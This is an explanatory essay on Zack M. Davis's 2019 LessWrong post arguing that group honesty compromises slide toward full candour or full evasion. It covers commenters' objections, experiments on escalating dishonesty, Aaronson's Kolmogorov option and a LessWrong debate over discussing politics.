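# "Speaking Truth to Power Is a Schelling Point": Zack M. Davis's argument about honesty norms

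## What does the post argue?

*Speaking Truth to Power Is a Schelling Point* is a short essay that Zack M. Davis posted on 30 December 2019 on LessWrong, an online forum about how to reason well. It is about a group whose members want accurate beliefs but suffer for holding some of them, because powerful outsiders dislike those beliefs. Davis argues that such a group has trouble keeping to a compromise in which it is honest when honesty does its members little harm and evasive when it would do them a lot. When the group decides how much to hide, it has to rely on beliefs that its earlier hiding has already shaped. And unless some halfway policy stands out as an obvious choice, the only two that do are complete candour and every evasion short of an outright lie.

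Davis is a programmer and a longtime member of the rationalist community around the forum LessWrong. During 2019 he was in a dispute with some of its leading writers, including Scott Alexander and LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, about language and gender categories, especially whether anything besides accuracy may decide where a category's boundary falls. In a memoir published in 2023, he recalls getting stuck on a personal account of this dispute in late 2019 and deciding to put its general lessons into separate essays. He wrote several around that time, and GreaterWrong's index of LessWrong posts on honesty lists three by him from the last three months of 2019. The essay about Schelling points doesn't mention the dispute, and it cites Alexander only to borrow an idea from him. When a commenter asked what the argument implied for LessWrong, Davis answered that he was trying to convey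 a philosophical idea and would rather not apply it to the website in that discussion.

### Schelling points and slippery slopes

Suppose a couple lose each other in a department store and have no way to call. Each wants to go wherever the other will go, and each knows the other is trying to do the same. If the store has one lost-and-found desk, both may well go there, half as a joke. They would choose it because it stands out and each expects the other to notice that, even though it is no better a place to wait than the shoe department. The economist Thomas Schelling uses this example in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). He called such a choice a focal point, and others now call it a Schelling point.

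Schelling thought a focal choice needs some kind of uniqueness as much as it needs prominence, since the couple cannot meet at the lost-and-found if the store has several. He tested this by asking people to pick a meeting place, without talking, on a map with one house and many crossroads. The eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

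A Schelling point need not be good for the people who settle on it. In another of Schelling's informal experiments, two players each named heads or tails and won money only if they matched. If both chose heads, player A won $3 and player B won $2. If both chose tails, A won $2 and B won $3. Sixteen of 22 A's chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 B's, even though B's stood to earn more from tails. Heads conventionally comes first, and the B's went along because they expected the A's to choose it. Calling a policy a Schelling point therefore means only that people can find it without discussion.

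It is harder to say why one choice stands out from the rest. Schelling's list of reasons includes precedent, symmetry and accident. According to the American Economic Association, game theorists rarely studied focal points in the decades after his book, partly because the phenomenon seemed mysterious and more like sociology than economics. Davis does not try to explain it. His Schelling points are choices that happen to be unusually salient "for whatever reason", and he extends the idea from several people to one person at different times, who also has to guess what his earlier and later selves will settle on.

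The extension matters because of the second idea, which comes from a 2012 post by Alexander. He asked why anyone should refuse a harmless step just because harmful steps lie beyond it, and answered with an imaginary story about Gandhi. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to swallow a pill that will turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses, because his current self does not want anyone to die. He is then offered $1 million for a pill that lowers his reluctance to kill by only 1%. This looks like a good bargain, because he would still be hardly a danger to anybody and could give the money to charity.

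Gandhi then gets the same offer repeatedly. The original Gandhi might decide that 95% is as low as he can safely go and plan to stop after five pills. But the decision about the sixth will fall to a 95% Gandhi, who minds violence slightly less. If every Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5% more murderous, but no more than that, then the 95% Gandhi goes down to 90%, the 90% Gandhi to 85%, and after twenty rounds there is no reluctance left.

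Alexander argues that a slope is slippery when changing a rule also changes people's opinions about how to change it next. He thinks people can stop partway down by committing in advance to defend a particular line, which he called a Schelling fence. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills, or give his most precious possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Either way, the fence is near the top of the slope, at a number with no special merit until Gandhi commits to it. Alexander also describes playing a computer game late at night and making himself stop at midnight, which works better than 12:10 because midnight is a round number.

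### The Emperor's grant money

Davis sets his story in the kingdom of Hans Christian Andersen's "The Emperor's New Clothes". Members of a coalition, his word for a group that builds shared beliefs in order to act on them, notice that the Emperor's new clothes do not exist. They could add this to their shared map, the beliefs they hold in common and reason from. But the coalition also wants a grant from the Imperial Endowment for the Arts and Sciences. Applying is long and onerous, and beliefs leak out during the process. The Emperor's men prefer not to fund coalitions that they catch believing unflattering things about him. Although the title mentions speaking truth to power, nobody in the story addresses the Emperor, and the members' problem is what they can tell each other without endangering the grant.

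Davis explains why the Emperor's men would punish a true belief that anyone with eyes could form by pointing out that people differ in how hard they look. Everyone has some use for true beliefs, but a rebel has an unusually strong reason to look for the ones that would embarrass the regime. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that 10 of 100 subjects are disloyal, and that 6 of the disloyal and 18 of the 90 loyal subjects have found out that the Emperor is naked. Of the 24 who know, a quarter are disloyal, compared with a tenth of the population and about a twentieth of those who don't know. An official who cares only about loyalty does better to fund those who don't know, even if he himself knows that the Emperor is naked.

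Loyal subjects can also see that knowing makes a person look disloyal, which gives them a reason to avoid learning. Davis stops there, but it follows from his premises that each loyal person who avoids learning makes knowledge more suspicious for the rest. If 6 disloyal people know and the number of loyal people who know falls from 18 to 6, the disloyal share of those who know rises from a quarter to half, so knowing becomes twice as incriminating.

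The coalition wants both a good map and the money, so Davis imagines it adopting a rule that members speak the truth unless doing so would make it at least x% harder to compete for grants, in which case they obfuscate. A higher x therefore means more honesty. Suppose three truths would make winning a grant 2%, 15% and 60% harder. With x at 1, the coalition hides all three. With x at 10, it puts only the 2% truth on its map, and with x at 50 it also adds the 15% truth.

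At x = 0, the coalition does anything short of outright lying to win grants, and even the smallest inconvenience justifies an evasion. As x goes to infinity, the "unless" clause drops away and the rule becomes simply to speak the truth. One commenter complained that the scale should end at 100%. That is nearly right if "harder" means a lower chance of winning, since no truth can reduce that chance by more than 100%. A coalition with x at exactly 100 would still hide truths that made a grant impossible, and any higher value would mean full candour. If "harder" means more work, there is no upper limit, so infinity is the natural endpoint. The choice of endpoint doesn't affect the argument.

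In Davis's account, members may play dumb, stonewall, filter the evidence or leave things out. They may violate the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, the ordinary expectations that a speaker will be relevant and say as much as the listener needs. They may also "gerrymander the relevant category boundaries", shifting definitions until an awkward fact falls outside them. Only outright lying is forbidden, because, Davis adds in a parenthesis, "that would be contrary to the moral law". The line reads as dry humour after such a list, and three days earlier he had posted an essay arguing that a ban on literal falsehood achieves less than people might think.

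The ban on lying still sets the bottom of the model's scale, x = 0, where the coalition misleads as much as it likes but never knowingly states a falsehood. The coalition will give up every other kind of honesty for a small gain in grant money, but it will not lie for any amount. Davis does not explain why the pressure that lowers x does not also weaken the ban.

### How the slide is meant to work

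The coalition now has to pick a value for x, and it must rely on its existing map to weigh the map's accuracy against the money. Davis applies the Gandhi example here. The current x determines which truths reach the map, and the members use that map when they next reconsider x. Choosing a rule therefore changes how the coalition makes later choices about it, which is Alexander's condition for a slippery slope.

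Davis doesn't explain why a coalition whose map is damaged by a low x would want to lower x further. In Gandhi's case, the pill weakens what he uses to judge the next pill, and in Davis's paraphrase it makes him both more violent and less averse to taking more. The damage to the coalition's map corresponds only to the first effect. Random errors in the map would not produce the second, since they would push x up about as often as down.

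A commenter under *Speaking Truth to Power Is a Schelling Point* supplied the missing step in the argument, writing that people who give way to social pressure distort their own view of the world in a way that makes further dishonesty seem justified, leading to a downward spiral. This is plausible because the coalition's map selectively omits truths that embarrass the Emperor. Suppose the map already leaves out the truth about his clothes, and a member then discovers that he has doubled a tax to pay his weavers. Anyone who knows about the clothes would see evidence of a large fraud, perhaps worth losing a grant over. A coalition reasoning from its map would conclude that the Emperor has expensive tastes, and leaving out the tax would look like a small sacrifice. Because the first omission makes the second seem less harmful, the group will tend to underestimate the harm of its evasions and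 settle on a lower x than it would have chosen with the full facts.

However, this step does not appear in the post, and it makes the argument depend on a psychological claim for which Davis offers no evidence. It also applies more to the group than to the member who hid the fact. Whoever noticed the clothes still knows about them and can reason from that fact privately, but the group can no longer use it when members deliberate together.

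Davis says that a slide of this sort tends to stop at Schelling points. He pictures a smooth continuum between perfect accuracy and flattering the Emperor, with no reason to choose an x of 37 over 36 or 38. But anyone can identify the two ends, "always" and "never", without a negotiation, so he concludes that x = ∞ and x = 0 are the only Schelling points.

That conclusion holds only in "the absence of distinguished salient intermediate points", which Davis assumes and does not argue for. If some rule in the middle stands out the way midnight does for the man at his computer game, a coalition could stop there without contradicting the model. Several commenters looked for such a rule. If the slide works as described, Davis has shown only that a compromise is hard to hold when nothing makes it stand out.

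Davis ends by suggesting that the tension between the two extremes "may tend to promote coalitional schisms". Schelling's point about uniqueness helps to explain why. Two conspicuous meeting places are worse than one, because people who set out separately can each make a sensible choice and still miss each other. Similarly, if some members expect the coalition to settle on candour and others expect it to settle on evasion, they have no obvious compromise, so the group may split.

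### Which extreme does the title favour?

In the body of the essay, Davis calls both candour and evasion "Schelling points" and "attractors", and never says that one is stickier or that more groups end up there. If anything, the mechanism he describes favours evasion. Gandhi's slope and the commenter's spiral both run downward, and Davis describes nothing that would carry a coalition back up from the middle. On that reading, a coalition can stay at x = ∞, full candour, if it never starts to slide, but one that does slide ends up at x = 0.

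The title mentions only one of the post's two Schelling points. It is literally accurate, since it calls speaking truth to power *a* Schelling point, but a reader who remembers the title and forgets the last paragraph will come away with a different thesis. A user called hillsump made this complaint on the Reddit forum r/TheMotte, writing that the text treats both extremes as Schelling points while the title suggests that truth-telling is the right one to focus on. Hillsump was inclined to believe that the extremes attract people, but thought the claim of two Schelling points needed more evidence, and added that a system with two points of attraction is inherently unstable.

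The remark about instability is too strong. A light switch is stable in both of its resting positions and unstable only in between, which is roughly what Davis claims about compromises. Two equally prominent points do make it harder for people to converge on one, but Davis's prediction of schisms already allows for that.

The complaint about the title is better. People favour heads over tails for no deep reason, and hillsump read the fable of the Emperor's clothes as an attempt to give candour a similar advantage with later generations by telling the story to children. A title that names only candour also favours it. But hillsump thought Davis's essay was either a bad argument or a kind of koan, a flawed argument meant to enlighten readers who wrestle with it. Davis quoted the comment under his own post and denied having planned any hidden message, at least consciously. He conceded, though,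 that it was "probably not a coincidence" that the title did not begin "Preferred Narratives of the Powerful Are".

Davis also conceded that the story's example favours his own position. Another commenter had asked why a lost grant should be the only penalty for honesty, when in the real world some truths can get a person jailed or killed, or a child bullied at school. Davis replied that readers could generalise for themselves, but acknowledged that he had been campaigning for people to speak up more bravely, and that grant money makes bravery look right because most people already feel that money corrupts. If the coalition's members had been protecting their families, the same model would have made conformity look right.

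## Does a compromise on honesty have to slide to an extreme?

Several commenters on *Speaking Truth to Power Is a Schelling Point* doubted that a position in the middle of Davis's scale is as hard to maintain as he argues. Some pointed to compromises that appear to have lasted, and others to forces his model leaves out.

### Compromises that have lasted

One commenter asked how LessWrong could have stood on such a slippery slope for over a decade. If Davis thought the site was sliding, the commenter wanted to turn the disagreement into concrete predictions about what it would be like in five years. Davis made no prediction in his reply, but he granted that his idea could be wrong and that this would reflect poorly on him, if not very poorly.

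Ten years without a collapse is decent evidence against a fast slide but weaker evidence against a slow one. Under Davis's model, members might not notice a slow slide because they would be judging the group's honesty using beliefs that already leave out the awkward facts. But someone could use that reply to explain away any amount of apparent stability, so the request for predictions was a good one. In 2019 someone could have listed unwelcome claims that members could still post without trouble, and anyone could have checked in 2024 which of them had become unsayable.

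Another commenter wrote that "basically no organisations exist at those Schelling points". This looks right for most universities, companies and charities, which admit some embarrassing facts and keep quiet about others. Davis could answer that these organisations are still moving toward one extreme or the other, but some universities have been compromising for centuries.

Alexander's essay on slippery slopes also describes exceptions that have held. He wrote that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years and people there have been fine with it. A commenter who cited this added that it doesn't seem to make much difference whether a country's free-speech law has that exception. Whether truth is a defence against libel does seem to matter. For a long time in England, it was a defence in civil cases but not in criminal ones.

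Alexander's explanation was that either tradition had turned such exceptions into new Schelling points or they were obvious to everyone except the deniers. The first possibility is a problem for Davis's argument, because precedent helps make a choice stand out, so a compromise that survives for a few years should become easier to hold. A coalition that has kept x at 20 for a decade has a reason to prefer 20 to 19 that it did not have on the first day.

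The comparison with law is limited, because precedent protects a line best when people can tell that someone has crossed it. A ban on Holocaust denial specifies its subject, and a court decides in public whether somebody has broken it. Davis's x is an estimate of how much harm telling a truth would bring. If a member starts hiding truths at 15 instead of 20, colleagues will struggle to find out, because they would need to see the truths the member has hidden. Precedent therefore favours compromises that exempt a whole subject, such as the Kolmogorov option, over those that set a threshold of harm.

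### Can the members agree on a number?

Another commenter observed that people can find a Schelling point without communicating, but that people who can communicate can converge on many other arrangements. The couple in Schelling's department store wouldn't need the lost-and-found desk if they had phones. Davis's coalition can talk, since he describes its members deliberating about x. The commenter agreed that it would be nice to have a standard that each person could work out alone, but doubted that it was worth giving up the ability to build traditions and reach approximate agreement. On Reddit, Hillsump similarly saw no reason why signals about the current consensus couldn't make an in-between position the obvious one.

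This is probably the most damaging objection to the missing middle. Davis's story contains material for a partial answer, which he doesn't use. Members can agree on a threshold of "20" in the abstract, but to decide whether the Emperor's clothes fall above or below it, they have to mention the clothes, and that conversation can leak as easily as the belief can. So they will often have to guess how their colleagues are applying the rule. Salience helps people most when they have to guess, and a rule of "always" leaves much less to guess about.

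Another commenter doubted that x is a single number. The commenter saw it as a ratio between dishonesty and social capital, so members would have to agree on how to measure both. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether members disagreed about values or about measurement. Members could also skew their estimates of either quantity to get the policy they wanted. Davis's x strictly requires only an estimate of how much a truth would hurt a grant application, but members could easily exaggerate that harm.

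This vagueness may help Davis's argument more than it hurts it, since a number that nobody can measure is hard to defend against a slightly lower one. A commenter gave a better reply, which was that language and norms divide the scale into steps. Groups usually have rules such as "don't bring it up" or "don't deny it if a colleague asks" rather than negotiated percentages, and a group could stop at either rule.

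The members may also want different things. One commenter objected that coalitions don't really share beliefs or goals, and that each member has a version that only partly matches the others'. Someone whose salary comes out of the grant will like evasion more than a colleague with private means. Schelling's informal heads-or-tails experiment gives some idea of how unequal payoffs affect a focal point. Heads was the popular choice in both roles, but random pairs of his players would have matched only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for people tossing coins. The sample is tiny, but it shows that many pairs can fail to coordinate even when most people on both sides make the same prominent choice. That fits Davis's remark about schisms better than it fits the idea of a whole coalition settling at one end.

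### Pressure from outside and secrets inside

One commenter imagined the slide going the other way, towards unconditional candour, and said that the penalty for honesty stops it. Many coalitions compete for favour, and the powerful tolerate some candour because they cannot police everyone. How much they tolerate varies from place to place, so the commenter expected different equilibria, with more candour in a democracy than under an authoritarian government.

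In Davis's terms, tolerance changes the cost of each truth but not x. The earlier coalition, with x at 10, spoke only the least costly of its three truths. If the Emperor dismisses half his inspectors and the costs fall from 2%, 15% and 60% to 1%, 7.5% and 30%, the same coalition will speak two of the three without becoming any braver. A group in a tolerant country could therefore look moderately honest for decades with an x close to zero. This weakens the argument from the scarcity of organisations at the extremes, but it also makes Davis's conclusion less alarming, because a low x does little damage where few truths are penalised.

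The commenter who questioned the single number also thought that outside pressures decide who joins and leaves a coalition, and that slippery slopes are more likely to come from the trade-offs on offer than from the coalition's values. Alexander's essay suggests how this might work. He imagines a country with 51 small religions, each with 1% of the population, and a hostile atheist 49%. If believers don't object when the government bans a few religions other than their own, the atheists soon have the numbers to ban the rest. Similarly, each truth that a coalition hides might drive out the members who cared most about it, leaving fewer people to object to the next omission. The coalition's x would then fall even if nobody's judgement got worse, so this kind of slide can happen without a distorted map.

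The same commenter also saw a pressure toward honesty. The commenter expected that if a coalition selects people for deceiving outsiders on its behalf, it will end up with people who also deceive the coalition. The commenter concluded that at some point the coalition has to give outsiders an accurate picture of the world too, or its own members will fail to build a good shared one.

The person who could think of no organisations at the extremes suggested a more unsettling way for a compromise to last. Suppose most members dislike lying and will bend their standards only when the advantage is truly necessary. Those who discover a dangerous truth leave it off the shared map, and perhaps write derisive takedowns of anyone who comes near it. The other members never learn it, so they can keep an idealistic standard of honesty, which leads them to resist any decline in x.

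This arrangement starts with the same omission as the downward spiral in the previous section, but here the missing fact spares most members from having to consider omitting anything, whereas in the spiral it makes the next omission look harmless. Which effect is larger probably depends on how often new awkward truths turn up. The arrangement also looks fragile, because an idealist who discovers the secret is the person most likely to announce it.

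### Three ways to revise a threshold

Davis says that the current x influences the coalition's choice of the next one, but he does not explain how. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a coalition that reviews its threshold at regular intervals.

| What the coalition does at each review | x at successive reviews | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers x by 5 | 20, 15, 10, 5, 0 | At 0 |
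| Moves x halfway towards 12 | 20, 16, 14, 13 | Settles at 12 |
| Doubles the distance between x and 12, starting just below | 11, 10, 8, 4, 0 | At 0 |
| Doubles the distance between x and 12, starting just above | 13, 14, 16, 20, 28 | Rises without limit |

Lowering x by 5 each time is Gandhi's pattern. If outside pressures set the 12, moving halfway towards it each time is closer to what the commenters had in mind when they wrote about competition and limited enforcement. A coalition following that rule would also rise if it started below 12, going from 4 to 8, 10 and 11. Under both rules the current x affects the next one, so we can't tell from that alone whether a group will slide to an extreme.

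If a rule f turns the current threshold into the next one, a compromise at x* can persist when f(x*) = x*. After a small disturbance, the coalition returns to x* if the slope of f there is between −1 and 1, and moves away if the slope is steeper. Moving halfway towards 12 means f(x) = 6 + x/2, which has a slope of one half, so the coalition returns to 12. Doubling the distance from 12 means f(x) = 2x − 12, which has a slope of 2, so the coalition moves away.

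Only the doubling rule produces the two "attractors" in Davis's last paragraph. The rule assumes that candour leads to more candour above some tipping point, and that evasion leads to more evasion below it. The first claim could be true, since a coalition that knows about the Emperor's clothes may see more reason to report on his taxes. But Davis does not argue for it, and steady pressure towards evasion would produce only one attractor.

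### Do small evasions grow?

Another commenter found the theory plausible and thought it would be very important if true, but noted that Davis had given no evidence and asked for some that people could check independently. Psychologists have tested parts of the theory, but mostly by studying outright lies, which Davis's coalition rules out.

Scientific American's *Liar, Liar* describes a 2016 experiment in which the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and her colleagues found that dishonesty can escalate. Eighty adults each advised a partner about how much money was in a jar of pennies. When advisers gained by misstating the amount, their misstatements grew over a block of trials, even if the partner gained too. The misstatements did not grow when only the partner gained. Brain scans of 25 participants linked the escalation to a weakening response in regions associated with emotion, mainly the amygdala.

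A coalition member who helps win a grant usually benefits along with the group, so the finding is relevant to Davis's story. But it points to a different cause. Sharot's participants seem to have lied more because lying came to feel less bad, and nothing suggests that their beliefs about the jar had become less accurate. Their final estimates were also still well below the highest the task allowed.

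Other experiments make the pattern look less general. *Cognitive load promotes honesty* reports that dishonesty declined slightly over time in a different task, and suggests that the method of payment might explain the difference. Sharot's team paid for one trial picked at random, while the other experiment paid for every correct trial, so its participants may have got used to the reward as well as to lying. A coalition that keeps every grant it wins is more like the participants who were paid for every correct trial.

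Nils Köbis and colleagues tested the slippery slope more directly, using a bribery game. According to Pacific Standard's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, 86 university students played the head of a construction company dealing with a public official. Some could first invite the official to a banquet, which gave them an advantage in bidding, and later offer a private holiday for a bigger advantage. Others could offer the holiday straight away. As Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption* explains, a slippery slope should have produced more large bribes among the players who could start small, but the odds of a large bribe were 4.82 times higher among those who could offer it immediately. If 20% of the players who could start small had given the holiday, for instance, that ratio would mean about 55% of the others did. In three further studies, large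 bribes were also more likely when players could offer them abruptly. This is evidence against the claim that people reach an extreme by small steps, though they may still jump there.

The most relevant evidence about groups comes from *Collaborative Dishonesty*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Margarita Leib and colleagues. It covers 87,771 decisions by 10,923 participants in 21 kinds of task where people could profit by lying together. Participants lied more as the tasks went on and when their partners lied more, but less when a third party would suffer for it. Leib later suggested that managers adopt zero-tolerance policies towards even small deceits, which amounts to insisting on complete honesty because small lies lead to more. But these groups were cheating someone else for money and weren't trying to form accurate beliefs together, so the results show that joint dishonesty can grow, but not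 that it corrupts a group's own deliberations.

*In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members' Decision-Making Behavior* reports an organisational experiment in which dishonesty rose over successive periods in an environment designed to encourage it. Participants behaved more honestly when they had seen a more generous offer in the previous period. This gives some support to the commenters who thought that a group's surroundings help set its level of honesty.

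Individuals often stop short of the most profitable lie when nobody is watching. *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* reviews experiments in which people could earn more by misreporting a die roll that only they had seen. They usually lied only a little, and only about 2.5% claimed the most profitable result regardless of what they had rolled. These experiments didn't involve repeated negotiations over a rule, so they can't show whether a moderate policy would last. *Unraveling the neural basis of repeated moral decisions* (2025) is more useful on that point. Its participants tended to repeat their earlier choices, trading consistency against reward. A preference for consistency could keep a coalition at x = 20 just as well as at either extreme.

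None of these results should carry much weight alone. Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, examined 286 statistical tests from 99 articles published before 2019 and estimated that only about 38% of the significant results would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly. He cautioned that this does not show any particular article to be wrong, and he expected results with large samples and very small p-values to be more reliable. The bribery study's 86 students and the 25 brain scans are both small samples.

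### Why people trust unconditional honesty

Even if compromises don't slide to an extreme, full candour might appeal to people in a way that compromises don't. In *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy*, Jensen, Levine and colleagues asked why people who approve of some lies still admire those who never consider lying. They compared unconditional honesty (telling the truth without finding out whom it will hurt) with "looking" (finding out first, then deciding whether to tell it).

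In their first study, 199 people read about an employee who asks a colleague's opinion of an ill-fitting suit just before a presentation. When participants knew that the employee had no other suit, 55% thought a lie was the most ethical answer. When they knew whether the employee could change clothes, 44% changed their verdict depending on which was true. Yet when they did not know, only 29% wanted the colleague to find out before answering, and 58% preferred simply telling the truth.

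The later studies measured how this affects a person's reputation. In the second, 240 participants judged someone who had reported a coin flip either without checking how the report would affect a partner's pay or after choosing to check. They rated the unconditionally honest person, who had not checked, as more moral (4.37 to 4.06 on a seven-point scale) and relied more on that person's advice. The gap in moral ratings was wider in a third study with 450 participants (5.48 to 4.68) and a fourth with 448 (6.00 to 4.89). Participants in the fourth study also preferred the unconditionally honest person as a friend, coworker, manager and leader.

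Jensen and colleagues attribute the preference to fear of harmful lies. Observers in the third study estimated that a person who looked had about a 25% chance of telling one. When real people played the game, 78 looked and learned that the truth would help their partner, and only one of them told the harmful lie. So people may trust candour partly because they are too suspicious of those who weigh consequences.

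The main studies concern harm to others, whereas Davis's coalition worries about harm to itself. A supplementary study is closer to his case. In it, looking meant checking how honesty would affect one's own pay, and participants rated this 4.22, against 5.32 for unconditional honesty. People would presumably think less of a coalition if they learned that it checks how each truth would affect its grant prospects. But these ratings are strangers' judgements of individuals, and they don't show that a group finds unconditional honesty easier to maintain.

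The fifth study, with 770 participants, is the most interesting for the missing middle. Some participants saw a person who looked but had first committed to reporting whichever result would earn the partner $5. Participants could read this commitment, which allowed lying only when it benefited the partner. With the commitment, unconditional honesty had no advantage, and both kinds of person scored 5.34. Without it, the scores were 5.41 for unconditional honesty and 4.69 for looking. The researchers also tested whether people marked down those who looked because they expected a slippery slope of deception, and found no evidence of it.

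A conditional rule can therefore earn as much trust as an absolute one if people can see it and know that it protects them. Davis's coalition would have trouble meeting either condition. Its rule protects its funding, and if it published the rule, the Emperor's men would learn that it had something to hide.

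## Can a group be candid about everything except a few dangerous subjects?

A group can limit its honesty by subject instead of by the harm that speaking would bring. Its members say what they think about most things but avoid a short list of topics, whatever the facts about them turn out to be. This rule is easier to enforce than the threshold x, since anyone can tell whether a colleague has raised a listed topic. One commenter on the essay proposed such a rule, the Kolmogorov option, as a salient point between Davis's two extremes.

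### The Kolmogorov option

In *The Kolmogorov option*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson named the policy after Andrey Kolmogorov, who laid the foundations of modern probability theory in the 1930s. Kolmogorov remained a leading Soviet scientist throughout Stalin's purges and never criticised them in public. Aaronson thinks Kolmogorov avoided fights he couldn't win to protect a small area where people could pursue the truth. He set up schools for mathematically gifted children and quietly sheltered Jewish researchers while the top mathematics programmes were turning Jewish students away.

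People who follow his example do honest work in subjects that the authorities don't understand or care about, such as pure mathematics or butterfly taxonomy. They help the regime against shared enemies and don't attack beliefs it considers essential. Meanwhile, they wait for the ideology to weaken enough for truth-tellers to bring it down together, which may not happen in their lifetimes.

Aaronson argues against speaking out alone because the authorities often already know the forbidden fact. Nearly everyone may know it, and the crime is to make it common knowledge, so that everyone knows that everyone else knows. A better argument is therefore a greater threat to the authorities. Officials who sincerely believe the ideology are no easier to persuade, because they take a well-supported heresy as the work of a cunning heretic.

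Keeping quiet about politics also has what Aaronson calls a dark side. It protects people only while the authorities are satisfied with silence. In 1936 Kolmogorov joined other mathematicians in testifying against his former mentor, Nikolai Luzin. By many accounts, the police had threatened to reveal Kolmogorov's relationship with another man, the mathematician Pavel Aleksandrov.

Some of Aaronson's readers thought Kolmogorov conceded too much, even leaving aside the testimony. One pointed out that many people died because of Lysenkoism, the state-backed rejection of Mendelian genetics, and asked whether even a small chance of preventing those deaths would have justified martyrdom. Another, who wondered how much it mattered that Kolmogorov feared for his physical safety, suggested that people who aren't in equal danger have no right to judge some accommodations to power, or to make them themselves.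 By that standard, Kolmogorov's example does little to justify similar accommodations by Davis's coalition, which is only afraid of losing a grant.

### A harmless falsehood about lightning

Alexander replied to Aaronson in *Kolmogorov Complicity And The Parable Of Lightning* (2017). He wasn't against the option, but he argued that it would do harm even under the silliest orthodoxy. He imagined every government, church and university insisting that thunder comes before lightning. Although nothing practical depends on this, scientists couldn't simply agree and get on with their work, because nobody can announce that lightning really comes first and that the rest is a polite pretence. They have to say that research has settled the matter, and some people will think they are sincere and try to correct the mistake.

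Alexander's real example is Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet mathematician who realised that his work on optimisation had implications for planned economies. He wrote to Stalin's government that it was running the economy wrongly and that he could help, and historians struggle to explain how he survived.

In the parable, the most curious people are the most likely to speak up. Good teachers produce more curious people, so the government closes good schools and promotes bad teachers. Other opinions common among lightning-heretics become suspect too. Careerists who will declare on camera that sound can travel faster than light end up running the physics departments.

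Alexander concluded that the Kolmogorov option does no harm only when it is common knowledge that the orthodoxy is false, in which case it would no longer be an orthodoxy. He called the option a "band-aid" that was better than nothing. His remedy was a whisper network, in which experienced dissenters find people who have started to notice the problem, tell them they may be right, and explain what they can't safely say. He saw that this would be risky. A student who hears the truth in confidence could later blackmail the teacher, and the secret police would treat the network as a group of heretics even though it kept the state from wasting its scientists.

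This danger differs from the slide that Davis describes because the forbidden subject can stay the same for decades while the authorities remove the people who are best at thinking about everything else. Davis's coalition would face a small version of the problem whenever it recruited someone. If nobody warned a newcomer about discussing the Emperor's clothes, the newcomer might mention them to the Emperor's men, but a warning would spread the belief that the coalition is trying to contain.

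### Calculators that never display 13

In December 2019, LessWrong members had a similar argument about their own forum. Wei Dai, a veteran user, had suggested relaxing its norm against discussing specific political issues. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed because he wanted somewhere to talk about AI safety and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) without readers associating him with political opinions he might not hold.

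Hubinger proposed taking contentious political discussions offline. He admitted that taking AI safety research offline would slow it considerably, but he thought little would be lost by moving political discussions, because online political debate is so bad at finding the truth. When Wei Dai cited a 2009 LessWrong debate about offensive speech as a success, Hubinger guessed that it had tainted AI safety by association.

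Davis answered Hubinger in a post arguing that it is easier to build a calculator that does arithmetic correctly than one that does it correctly but never displays 13, because the second needs everything the first has plus a way to hide the answer. He thought it would likewise be easier to build a community that reasons well than one that reasons well but never contradicts the Pope. He added that AI risk had looked disreputable to serious academics twenty years earlier, and that people who put their reputations first would not have noticed the risk.

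One commenter thought the second calculator would be hardly any harder to build, because the programmer could write an ordinary calculator and add a line at the end that shows an error message if the answer is 13. Someone using it to find cosines would never notice, since a cosine is never 13. The commenter thought that questions about AI were similarly remote from the taboo subjects. If one of those subjects did become crucial, the group could speak up about that one alone, after a lot of consultation to guard against the "unilateralist's curse". The curse is that when many people could each take an action alone, the one who does is likely to be whoever most overestimates its benefits.

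Davis replied that people use calculators for problems with many steps. The calculator may display 14, the answer to (6 + 7) + 1, but someone who enters the part in brackets first gets an error message and can't continue. Someone who instead works out 6 + (7 + 1) adds 6 to 8 and gets the answer. Addition is normally associative, meaning that the grouping makes no difference, but under the ban it does. The ban also stops infinitely many other calculations that have 13 as an intermediate result.

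Such calculations can be common even when the final answer is almost never 13. If someone adds ten random digits from 1 to 9, the final total is 13 less than one time in a million, but the running total lands on 13 about one time in five.

Whether this answers the commenter depends on where the ban applies. A calculator that can't display 13 can still use it internally to reach 14, but not if someone has to read 13 off the screen and type it back in. A group's reasoning is often like the second case, because one member's conclusion is another's starting point and has to be communicated in words. Hubinger's offline conversations would let some members share the conclusion, but anyone who couldn't attend would not hear it.

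The commenter was less worried about this, and said they knew academics who avoid the taboos in public but "get everything 100% right" in private. Davis replied that taxpayers fund academic departments so that outsiders can have accurate information too. Another commenter pointed out that a programmer can add the error message only because people already understand addition. People still working out the rules of addition from examples could go badly wrong if they had to believe that 6 + 7 was 15. The commenter thought people were similarly confused about human preferences and politics.

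Soviet science gives some support to Davis's point about entangled facts. A reader of Alexander's parable recalled a Soviet paper that claimed its experiments contradicted Mendel's laws. Kolmogorov used probability theory to show that the results confirmed them, and Lysenko replied that mathematics had no authority over biology. Kantorovich's mathematics likewise led him to economics, another dangerous subject. But Kolmogorov and Kantorovich both survived and kept doing mathematics, so a safe subject can overlap with a dangerous one without being ruined.

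The damage also depends on the subject. Most people lose little by lacking an accurate view of a national policy they can't influence. But a commenter under Davis's memoir, *If Clarity Seems Like Death to Them*, raised the case of city governments distorting their violent crime figures, which could mislead someone choosing where to live. Another commenter, on the calculator post, had looked at r/TheMotte, where many rationalists went to argue about politics, and judged that the community would have been no more wrong on any major issue without those arguments. That is only one person's impression, but Davis offered no example of a mistake about AI that the norm had caused.

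Davis was also asking for less than the calculator example suggests. He was happy to send political arguments to a separate forum, and he proposed using pseudonyms and having curious thinkers defend each other from attack. He mainly objected to Hubinger's demand that the discussion leave no public record. A commenter pointed out that AI risk had always been obviously important if true, so people who defended only important unpopular truths would still have defended it. Davis conceded the point with a "touché", though he doubted that the community chose its battles that way.

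### Hidden agendas

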